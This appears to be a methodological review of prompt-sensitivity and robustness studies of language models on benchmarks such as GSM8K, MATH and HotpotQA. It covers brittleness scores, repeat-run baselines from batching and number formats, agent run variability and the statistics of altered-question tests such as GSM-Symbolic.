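For their main measure of sensitivity, Romanou and colleagues separated variation between questions from variation between wordings. Let *p* be the share of wordings in which a model solves a given question. Then

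total variance = variance of *p* across questions + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term reflects difficulty, because some questions are easy for the model however they are worded and others are hard. The second reflects how much the model's correctness varies across wordings of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total. If the model always solves one question, never solves another and solves a third in half its wordings, the total variance is 0.25. Difficulty accounts for 0.167 of this and wording for 0.083, so the brittleness score is one third.

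Romanou and colleagues report brittleness scores of roughly half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. A score can be high even when rewording affects few questions. A model that solves 99 of 100 questions in every wording and the other in half its wordings also scores about 50%, because the questions vary so little in difficulty that the unstable one accounts for half the total variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the score also includes ordinary variation between runs, and they call their estimate an upper bound for this reason.

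The two free-form benchmarks gave mixed results. On GSM8K, padding hurt Qwen3 32B considerably, while Llama 3.3 70B held up well and improved under some changes. On HumanEval, splitting words in the prompt led models to copy the stray spaces into their code. A variable called "number" became "numbe r", so the program failed its tests even when the logic was right.

### Stable averages, unstable questions

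Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the questions, so their work is more relevant to rewording than a study of templates. They used samples from GSM8K and MATH, along with two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. In grading the mathematics, they accepted equivalent numerical forms. Four LLM judges labelled each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and at least three had to agree on the label.

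Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the original's result differs from the majority result across its paraphrases. This is stricter than the inconsistency rate because one failed paraphrase out of eight isn't a mismatch. For mathematics, it also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

GPT-4o's losses and gains on MATH cancelled out. It solved 79.2% of 144 original questions and, by majority result, 79.2% of the paraphrased ones, yet the mismatch rate was 9.7%, or 14 questions. The flip rates that Faghih and colleagues report imply that it solved seven of these only in their original wording and seven only when paraphrased.

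On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the originals and 93.6% by majority result, but only 89.7% when every wording counted equally. Its mismatch rate was 3.1%. So when GPT-4.1 failed on a paraphrase, it had usually solved most of the other wordings of the same question. Either occasional real failures or occasional faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern.

A stricter check on the paraphrases suggests that faulty ones caused between a quarter and a half of the stronger models' mismatches. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, the GSM8K mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. It stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5 and rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%, for the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B. The weak models' instability therefore looks genuine, or at least isn't due to paraphrases that GPT-5 can recognise as faulty.

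Counting a change from one wrong answer to another as an inconsistency matters most for weak models. Faghih and colleagues estimated how often two randomly chosen wordings of a question give different results. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the figure was 8% when they compared only correctness and 10% when they compared the numerical answers. For Qwen3 0.6B, the figures were 23% and 42%, because that model makes many errors and its wrong answers often differ from each other.

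They also extended "both solved" to many variants by counting a question only if the model solved it in every wording. These results should be read with caution, because the paper gives two values for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K under the same definition, 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. They separately counted the questions that the model solved in at least one wording. GPT-3.5 solved 80.6% of the original GSM8K questions but 94.4% in at least one wording, and they interpret the gap as knowledge that the model has but can't reliably retrieve. Any method that gives the model several attempts should produce some of this gain.

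### Whether written reasoning helps

The Qwen3 models' mismatch rate usually fell when Faghih and colleagues turned on extended reasoning. For the 8B model on MATH, it fell from 8.4% to 2.2%, while accuracy on the original questions rose from 81% to 100%. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that makes fewer errors has less room to be inconsistent. The benefit was small where the model was already strong. On GSM8K, the 14B model's mismatch rate fell only from 3.3% to 3.1%.

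Romanou and colleagues found a weaker effect. Chain-of-thought reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Lunardi and colleagues found that consistency fell by about 7% when they asked for reasoning, but they used older models, several of which couldn't follow the method reliably. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Qwen3's extended reasoning comes from training, whereas many of the models in the Lunardi study were only told to reason.

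### How much of the disagreement is real

| Study | What changed | Test | How answers were read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Instruction template | 7 models; MATH and five other benchmarks | Conventional grading and an LLM judge |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typing errors, padding, additions, paraphrases | 8 models; six multiple-choice benchmarks, GSM8K, HumanEval | A letter inside a tag, for multiple choice |
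| Faghih and colleagues | Question wording | 13 models; GSM8K, MATH, SimpleQA, TruthfulQA | Normalised values; LLM judges for factual answers |
| Lunardi and colleagues | Question wording | 34 models; six multiple-choice benchmarks | The most probable next token |

These studies' results for average accuracy under paraphrase are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Brittlebench, when the prompt had no worked examples, the worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by less than 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5. Faghih and colleagues found changes of typically 0 to 5 points. Lunardi and colleagues describe the decline as significant, but their test could detect very small declines. They drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings and checked whether the original score was above the middle half of the results. On MMLU, it was for 28 of the 34 models. Each mixture contained thousands of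 questions, which makes the middle half narrow, so even a slight drop would put the original score above it.

The studies also agree that average scores can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Lunardi and colleagues found that models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of questions across six wordings. In Hua and colleagues' human grading, correctness changed on 32% of MATH questions across 12 templates. Hua and colleagues' claim that earlier work overstated sensitivity is well supported for average scores, especially for log-likelihood scoring. It doesn't extend to individual questions, because the standard deviation of average accuracy doesn't measure changes on each question.

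Brittleness scores and mismatch rates can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* across wordings, the chance that two random wordings disagree on right or wrong is 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice Brittlebench's wording term. GPT-4.1's disagreement rate of 8% on GSM8K corresponds to a wording variance of about 0.04. Its average accuracy of 89.7% gives a total variance of about 0.092. Dividing the first by the second would give a brittleness score of a little over 40%, while the mismatch rate for the same model and questions is 3.1%.

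The studies differ on how stable rankings are, partly because they compared different models. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two neighbouring models is enough to count, and with six models it still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Some of these models were originally only two or three points apart. Lunardi and colleagues compared models with average scores from 24% to 87% and found that rankings held up well. Kendall's tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so paraphrasing reversed the order of fewer than about 5% of model pairs.

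Researchers still disagree about how typing errors and stray spaces affect large models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typing errors and 6.5 to extra spaces, and Hua and colleagues tested nothing comparable. Regrading Brittlebench's saved outputs with a judge would show how many of the lost answers were correct but in the wrong form, but not how many would have changed anyway if the same prompt had been run twice. Greedy decoding reduces that variation but doesn't always remove it, and Faghih and colleagues, who also used deterministic decoding, report no repeated runs.

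## Measuring how often answers change when the question does not

If researchers run each question only once, they can't tell whether a paraphrase changed the model's answer or whether the answer would also have changed on a second run of the original. They have to rerun the unchanged question and measure how often the answer changes. An inconsistency rate means little without this repeat-run baseline.

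### Why two identical runs can differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position, it computes a score *z* for every possible token, and the probability of choosing token *i* is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. If two tokens have a 60% and a 40% chance at temperature 1, they have about 64% and 36% at 0.7. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, which is greedy decoding. Not every model offers this setting. *M-GATE*, a multilingual benchmark, had to leave the temperature out of its requests to some reasoning models because they don't accept zero, as *M-GATE* (2026) explains.

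Greedy decoding removes the random choice, but the scores can still vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one by one gives 1, because each sum rounds back down to 1.

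The order of addition depends on the type and number of processors, and on how many requests the server handles together. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration with Qwen3-8B. With a batch of eight identical prompts, the greedy output diverged from that of a single-prompt run at token 58, but batches of 32 and 128 matched the single-prompt run. Customers of a commercial service can't control how many other requests share a batch with theirs.

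Such tiny differences matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the solution can change.

Agents have a further source of variation, because a tool may return different results. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) describes a news search that returned different headlines for the same dates when the researchers repeated it. An agent that searches live Wikipedia has the same problem whenever someone edits an article. Researchers can avoid it by saving the documents and searching the saved copy. (Deliberately corrupting tool results is a different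 experiment, and belongs with the HotpotQA studies.)

### Deriving the baseline

Suppose a model gives answer *k* to a question with probability *p*ₖ. Two independent runs both give that answer with probability *p*ₖ². They agree on some answer with probability Σ*p*ₖ², so they disagree with probability

*D* = 1 − Σ*p*ₖ²

If the model answers 8 to the baker's problem 80% of the time and 16 the other 20%, then *D* = 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. Two runs disagree almost a third of the time, even though the model usually gets the problem right.

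Suppose 40% of a benchmark's questions are like this and the model always gives the same answer to the rest. The baseline for the whole benchmark is then 0.4 × 0.32, or 12.8%. If a study reports an inconsistency rate of 18% under paraphrase, only 5.2 points are above the baseline, and some of those may come from semantic drift or strict scoring.

Subtracting the baseline in this way assumes that the model is about as changeable on the paraphrase as on the original. Let *q*ₖ be the probability of answer *k* to the paraphrase. An original run and a paraphrase run disagree with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ, which one can rearrange as

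½(*D*ₚ + *D*_q) + ½Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

The first part is the average of the two repeat rates. The second is zero if the paraphrase does not change the probabilities and grows the more it changes them, so it measures the effect of wording.

A study should repeat the variants as well as the originals, because a paraphrase can make a model's answers more consistent. If the paraphrase led the model to answer 8 every time, the two versions would disagree in only 20% of comparisons, while repeats of the original disagree with each other in 32%. Subtracting that 32% would give −12 points, although the wording plainly had an effect. If both versions are repeated, the average disagreement between repeats is 16% (32% for the original and 0% for the paraphrase), and the effect is 4 points.

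### How large the baseline is at temperature zero

For mathematics, the most direct evidence is a control experiment in *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of which problems a model becomes able or unable to solve when it trains on its own solutions. The control ran Qwen3-8B without this training twice on 200 MATH problems, using greedy decoding. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, so 7.5% of the results changed while accuracy moved by 1.5 points. Repeating the whole comparison gave 8.0% and 4.5%.

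They then tested whether batching was responsible. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 results changed between runs, compared with 4 when they sent one request at a time. Batching therefore caused most of the variation in this setup. The counts rise to 25 and 5 if they include every change in the extracted answer, even from one wrong answer to another. A perturbation study that ran 64 requests at once could have reported an inconsistency rate of 12.5% without changing any of the questions.

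How often answers change depends heavily on how many of the questions the model solves only some of the time. Xu and colleagues chose 1,163 such problems, and 18.9% of the results under greedy decoding changed.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With the 16-bit format BF16, more than 90% of one reasoning model's outputs on MATH problems differed somewhere between combinations, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was about one percentage point. Most of the differences in the text evidently either didn't affect the score or cancelled out. The 32-bit format FP32 reduced the share of differing outputs to 2.2% but doubles memory use and running time.

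*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Faghih and Cheng's paraphrase study, does include repeated runs. It covers four models on GSM8K and two factual benchmarks, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. Correctness differed between repeated greedy runs of the same wording in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and between different wordings in up to 16.4%.

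They also compared the effects of rewording a question and rerunning it at temperature 0.7, with seven wordings of each question and five runs of each wording. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between runs of the same wording.

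This is good evidence that rewording has an effect beyond chance, though some of the gap may come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. People agreed with the automatic check of the paraphrases on 97 to 98% of pairs. If the other 2 to 3% were faulty, 4 to 6% of comparisons between two paraphrases would include at least one faulty paraphrase. That couldn't account for the whole 10.6-point gap on TruthfulQA, but it could account for a smaller gap.

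### When the repeat rate is zero

A researcher with full control of the hardware can sometimes make greedy runs exactly repeatable. The baseline rate of answer changes is then zero, and every change under paraphrase seems to come from the wording. The paraphrase study *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) takes this view, claiming that greedy decoding removes sampling noise "entirely" and that any remaining variation is structural.

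Greedy decoding hides near-ties. Suppose that at one point in the baker's problem, the model gives 50.1% to a token that leads to 8 and 49.9% to one that leads to 16. It will answer 8 on every run. A paraphrase that shifts the probabilities by 0.2 percentage points will change the answer to 16, but so might an extra space. The change affects anyone relying on the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model had trouble with the new wording in particular.

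In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed the number format. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the last bit. Switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format, changed Qwen2.5-3B's result on 19 of 100 GSM8K problems. The model solved nine of these only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its accuracy went from 27% to 28%. For Llama 3.2 3B, which solved 66%, only 2% of results changed.

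Near-ties between the top two tokens explain much of this. With a smaller model, TinyLlama, 59 of 100 GSM8K outputs differed between the two formats. In 30 of those, the top two tokens had exactly equal BF16 scores where the outputs first differed. Digits were also eight times as common among the changed tokens as elsewhere, which is a problem for arithmetic.

One remedy is to test a trivial edit, such as an extra line break, alongside the paraphrase. If the answer changes in 0% of cases when the original question is rerun, 11% with the trivial edit and 18% with the paraphrase, then the paraphrase adds 7 percentage points to what almost any edit would cause.

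In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue for such controls in general. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They recommend a control that alters about as many tokens as the edit being tested, because larger edits tend to change the output more.

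A paraphrase can replace half the words in a question, and no trivial edit changes that much, so a control made of trivial edits will probably understate the effect of an edit that large. Some trivial edits are also harmful, as Brittlebench showed with quotation marks, so averaging over several small edits is safer than relying on one.

The other remedy is to sample at a temperature above zero and run both versions repeatedly. For the near-tied problem, the answers 8 and 16 then appear about equally often in either wording. Two runs disagree about half the time with or without the paraphrase, so the share of disagreement that the formula assigns to the wording is correctly close to zero.

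### Ten runs of a ReAct agent on HotpotQA

Mehta's 8,000 runs, ten per question at temperature 0.7, also show how much a ReAct agent varies from run to run. The search tool always returned the same results for the same query, so any variation came from the model. An action sequence is the series of searches, retrievals and other tool calls in a run.

| Model | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | Accuracy with at most 2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more |
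|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Different sequences can end in the same answer, so these counts don't give the baseline for a perturbation study. Mehta also measured answer consistency, the share of runs that gave the most common answer. For Llama, it was 76.6% on 79 chained questions. Depending on how the other answers were spread, two runs would disagree between a quarter and nearly half of the time. An inconsistency rate of 30% under paraphrase could therefore be entirely ordinary variation for this agent.

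Some of that disagreement may come from how answers were matched. On 21 comparison questions, Llama was right 80.0% of the time, yet the most common answer accounted for only 62.4% of runs. If the correct answers to each question had all been worded alike, the most common answer would have accounted for at least 80% of runs, so Llama was probably giving the same correct answer in several forms.

Llama's runs had taken different actions by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on the questions where its runs diverged this early and 85.8% on the others. Mehta concludes that the first search largely determines the rest of the run. A second measure in the same paper puts the split even earlier, with only 38% of pairs of Llama runs agreeing at the first step. The two figures are hard to reconcile, unless a change of search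 terms counts as a new action in only one of them.

Consistency goes with correctness partly because easy questions produce both. Mehta sorted the questions by how often the four models got them right. Among the easy questions, consistent ones still had higher accuracy for Gemini (by 16.5 points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude, which got nearly all of them right. Between 5.5% and 10% of questions, depending on the model, had consistent runs (few distinct action sequences) but a wrong majority answer. These consistent errors are why a majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by no more than 2 points.

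Lowering the temperature didn't always make the agent repeatable. In a small test of 20 questions, each run five times at temperature zero, Claude and Gemini took the same sequence of actions every time they were given the same question, but GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 2.3. Temperature settings also don't always work as expected. Gemini's service produced nearly identical runs at 0.7 until Mehta changed a second sampling setting, and the portfolio researchers found that GPT-5 models accept only temperature 1.

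Larger tests at temperature zero have been run on coding agents. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts by the same agent, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. A coding agent takes many more steps than Mehta's question-answering agent, so the figure doesn't apply to HotpotQA, but it makes it hard to assume that a ReAct agent's results never change when the question stays the same.

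### Agents that call more kinds of tools

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested agents with ten tools for jobs such as searching email and creating calendar events. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences per task, and a Llama model was again the most variable.

The agents varied less in which tools they called than in the arguments they passed to them (search terms, dates and other inputs). On a scale where 1 means identical, the tool sequences scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" lowered the argument score to 0.52. When runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time, which fits Mehta's finding that runs diverge early.

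Yagubyan reports that varied tool sequences were associated with failure, but varied arguments were not. Task-and-model combinations with consistent sequences succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if the agent called every required tool. An agent that skipped a required tool in some runs was therefore inconsistent and also marked wrong in those runs. The finding that arguments don't matter may not hold for HotpotQA, where a different search term can bring up different documents.

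Yagubyan acknowledges other limits of the study. It used only three or four tasks of each type, one temperature and one system prompt. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so real services would probably add variation. Because the final replies were free text that almost never matched word for word, the study does not report how often the agents' answers disagreed in substance.

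### How many repeats a study needs

Return to the example with a baseline of 12.8% and an inconsistency rate of 18%. Suppose the study has 200 questions and compares one pair of runs per question for each rate. The standard error of a rate *r* from *N* questions is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*N*), which gives

- √(0.128 × 0.872 / 200) = 2.4 points for the baseline
- √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 2.7 points for the inconsistency rate
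- √(2.4² + 2.7²) = 3.6 points for the difference.

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of 5.2, runs from −2 to 12 points. It includes zero, so we can't tell from this study whether the paraphrases had any effect. With all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4 points and the interval runs from about 2.5 to 8. This calculation treats the two rates as independent, but the same unstable questions tend to raise both, so the true standard error is usually a little smaller. Researchers can estimate it by repeatedly resampling whole questions.

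Running each question more times also helps, but only up to a point. The table shows the baseline's standard error in this example, in percentage points, when a study compares every pair of runs for each question.

| Runs of each question | 200 questions | 1,319 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Some error remains even with unlimited runs per question, because another sample of questions would contain a different share of unstable ones. Five runs of each original and each variant are a sensible default for an average over a benchmark. Beyond that, adding questions usually helps more than adding runs.

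Claims about a single question need many more runs. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time, the standard error of that share after n runs is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 13 percentage points for ten runs and 7 for thirty. Yagubyan recommends at least thirty runs. Xu and colleagues ran each problem 128 times and still counted it as newly solved only if the success rate rose to at least 59%, and as lost only if it fell below 41%.

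## Grade-school arithmetic: what altered GSM8K questions have shown

In 2023, Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to GSM8K questions. Li and colleagues list the set at 58,052 questions. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe the added sentences as plausible but logically irrelevant, and note that they often confused models. Later studies changed names, numbers, spelling and the number of steps. By 2024, some researchers had concluded that current models imitated solutions they had seen in training and did not really reason.

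### Eight changes with very different effects

In GSM-Plus, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.25% on the original questions to 85.58% on the altered ones, while people's accuracy rose slightly. Weaker models' accuracy fell further, from 73.62% to 61.19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 56.71% to 40.04% for Llama 2 70B.

These averages combine eight kinds of change, some of which barely lowered accuracy. Most models kept their accuracy, or gained a little, when Li and colleagues rephrased a question or replaced its numbers with others of the same length. The rephrasing result surprised them because they expected models to be sensitive to wording. Changing whole numbers to fractions or decimals lowered accuracy more. When a question needed an extra arithmetic step, accuracy fell by more than 40% for most models other than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the open models failed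 almost every time, often by inventing a solution.

Only two of the eight changes, rephrasing and adding distractors, were meant to keep both the problem and its answer. GPT-4's drop of almost 8 points therefore mostly measures something other than sensitivity to wording.

With distractors added to the questions, MAmmoTH-13B, which writes a program to solve each problem, lost 40.6% of its accuracy, while Abel-13B, which reasons in prose, lost 31.8%. Both models started from Llama 2 13B but were trained on different data. A program does the arithmetic reliably, but the model still has to decide which numbers to put in it.

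GPT-4 solved both the original and the variant in 81.54% of pairs. It follows that it solved only the original in 11.7% and only the variant in 4.0%, so almost 16% of pairs changed between right and wrong, while accuracy fell by only 7.7 percentage points. The paper reports that people solved both versions in 92.11% of pairs, but this can't be right, because their accuracy on the two sets means they must have solved both in at least 95.5%.

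### Typing errors, chosen and random

Rephrasing questions lowered accuracy only slightly in GSM-Plus, but a single typo could lower it more. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6% with one character edit per question, and to 19.2% with eight.

Gan and colleagues chose these edits to cause failure. Their program used the model's own gradients to find the words that most affected its output, then tried several errors in those words, such as a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. It kept the error that did most to make the model reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", and repeated the search on the edited text. The drops therefore approximate the worst that a few typing errors can do. They also tested errors in random places,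 which are closer to ordinary typing mistakes.

| Model | Original questions | Random errors | Four chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |

Random errors lowered Mistral-7B's score by 4.5 points and had almost no effect on the other two models. The errors in Vicuna's last column were chosen to make Mistral-7B fail, so some of them harm models in general.

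GPT-4 was less affected than Mistral-7B by the errors chosen for Mistral-7B. Its accuracy on 100 questions fell from 88% to 87% with one edit and to 81% with eight. Gan and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair for one or two edits but understates the drop with eight. These results also don't show GPT-4's worst case, because nobody searched for the errors that would hurt it most. Brittlebench found larger losses for recent models using random errors, but those errors were much denser, affecting about half the words.

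### GSM-Symbolic: one hundred questions, fifty versions of each

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, drew the strongest conclusion from altered GSM8K questions. They picked 100 test questions at random and turned each into a template, with rules to keep the numbers sensible. A program filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test, or 5,000 questions in all.

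They checked that the original numbers fitted each template and produced the original answer, and they read ten samples from every template. They also rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. The 25 models were 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models. Every prompt contained eight worked examples with written reasoning.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was high compared with the 50 scores on the altered tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included some test questions. Scores also varied among the altered tests. Gemma 2 9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst.

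GSM-Symbolic also changed names and numbers separately. When only the names changed, a model's scores varied less and centred close to its original GSM8K score. Changing the numbers lowered the scores and spread them out more, and changing both had the largest effect.

GSM-Symbolic also made the problems longer by adding clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so 60 minutes cost $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which lowers the answer to $18.

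The last experiment used GSM-NoOp, a set of questions with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The name comes from "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
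| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The drops of up to 65% reported in the paper's abstract come from the set with irrelevant clauses. Changing names and numbers lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by about 4 points and did not lower GPT-4o's. So even in 2024, the best models were nearly unaffected by the substitutions the benchmark is named for.

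Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models can't reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They cite the results on longer problems as support, because accuracy fell faster with each added clause. If each clause carried the same risk of error, accuracy would fall by the same proportion each time. Gemma 2 27B kept 91% of its accuracy after the first addition but only 79% of what remained after the second. However, as they acknowledge, a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. The phone bill discount requires a comparison and a multiplication at the end of an already longer calculation. And o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, showed no decline.

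### What the irrelevant clauses ask of a reader

In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted those five and answered 185.

Other examples are less clear-cut. A shopper buys supplies that cost $291, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. In another problem, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39.

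The models misread both questions, but words such as "assuming" and "if" usually introduce information that the solver should use. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only necessary information, which could have taught them to try to use every number. A student who had seen only such problems might do the same. The paper reports no human scores on GSM-NoOp, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from poor reasoning and how much from misleading questions.

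Examples in the prompt didn't reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, so the models only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Some models' scores barely changed, but some models that were weaker on ordinary GSM8K questions improved a great deal, which fits poorly with the researchers' view that examples can't solve the problem.

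### The dispute over statistical significance

The smaller drops, from new names and numbers, led to an argument about statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 scores on altered questions differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. For Gemma 2 27B, the 50 scores had a standard deviation of 2.56 points, so the standard error of their mean was 2.56/√50, or 0.36 points, about a tenth of the 3.7-point drop.

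But the original score is also an estimate. It comes from one attempt at each of 100 questions, so at 92% its standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/100), or 2.7 points. The same drop is only about 1.4 of these standard errors, which could easily be chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this objection in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* and argued for a test that compares two samples.

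In their revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. Ivanova's test treats each answer as a draw with some probability of success. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a system that understands a question will solve it whatever names it contains, and that a system that doesn't will fail every time. By this argument, a model that solved the original should solve every renamed version. They show that Gemma 2 9B doesn't, and say that other models behave similarly.

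This is a reasonable way to look at renamed questions, but it supports a claim about how often results change on individual questions, whereas the headline finding was a drop in average accuracy. To show that names caused the changes, a study would also need to compare them with the changes that occur when the original questions are rerun or trivially edited. Even people don't meet this standard. The human solvers in GSM-Plus got about 3% of the original questions wrong, though some of those questions may have been faulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people vary too, but believe they vary very little on such simple arithmetic.

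### Why fifty variants are not fifty independent questions

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a method that accounts for the shared templates.

Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 100 templates and always fails the other 20, whatever the names and numbers. All 50 variants of a template then give the same result, so the 5,000 answers provide only 100 independent results for estimating the model's accuracy on grade-school problems in general. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would give √(0.8 × 0.2/5,000), or 0.6 points. Real models are less extreme, but their results on variants of one question still tend to agree.

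Długosz and colleagues handled this with a mixed model, a regression that gives every template its own level of difficulty. For a question from template *t*, with a probability *p* of a correct answer,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*V* + *u*ₜ

where *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term *u*ₜ, called a random intercept, is high for easy templates and low for hard ones. The coefficient *β*₁ then measures the effect of being a variant, after allowing for the template's difficulty.

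The coefficient *β*₁ is easier to read as an odds ratio, exp(*β*₁). A ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of success on a variant are half those on its original. If the model has an 80% chance of success on the original, its odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1 on the variant, which is a 67% chance. A 99% chance would fall only to 98%. The same ratio can therefore mean a large drop on questions where success is uncertain and almost none on easy ones.

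To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement, keeping each template's original together with its variants, and refitted the regression. They repeated this 2,000 times for each model and used the results to test significance at the 5% level (two-sided).

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect. The table includes three of them and two that fell short.

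| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (95% interval) | P value | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (0.13–0.39) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.11–0.79) | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.19–0.96) | 0.042 | 0.588 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | 0.48 (0.21–1.07) | 0.078 | 0.864 |
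| Gemma 2 27B | 90.0% | 87.6% | 0.58 (0.14–1.81) | 0.378 | 1.000 |

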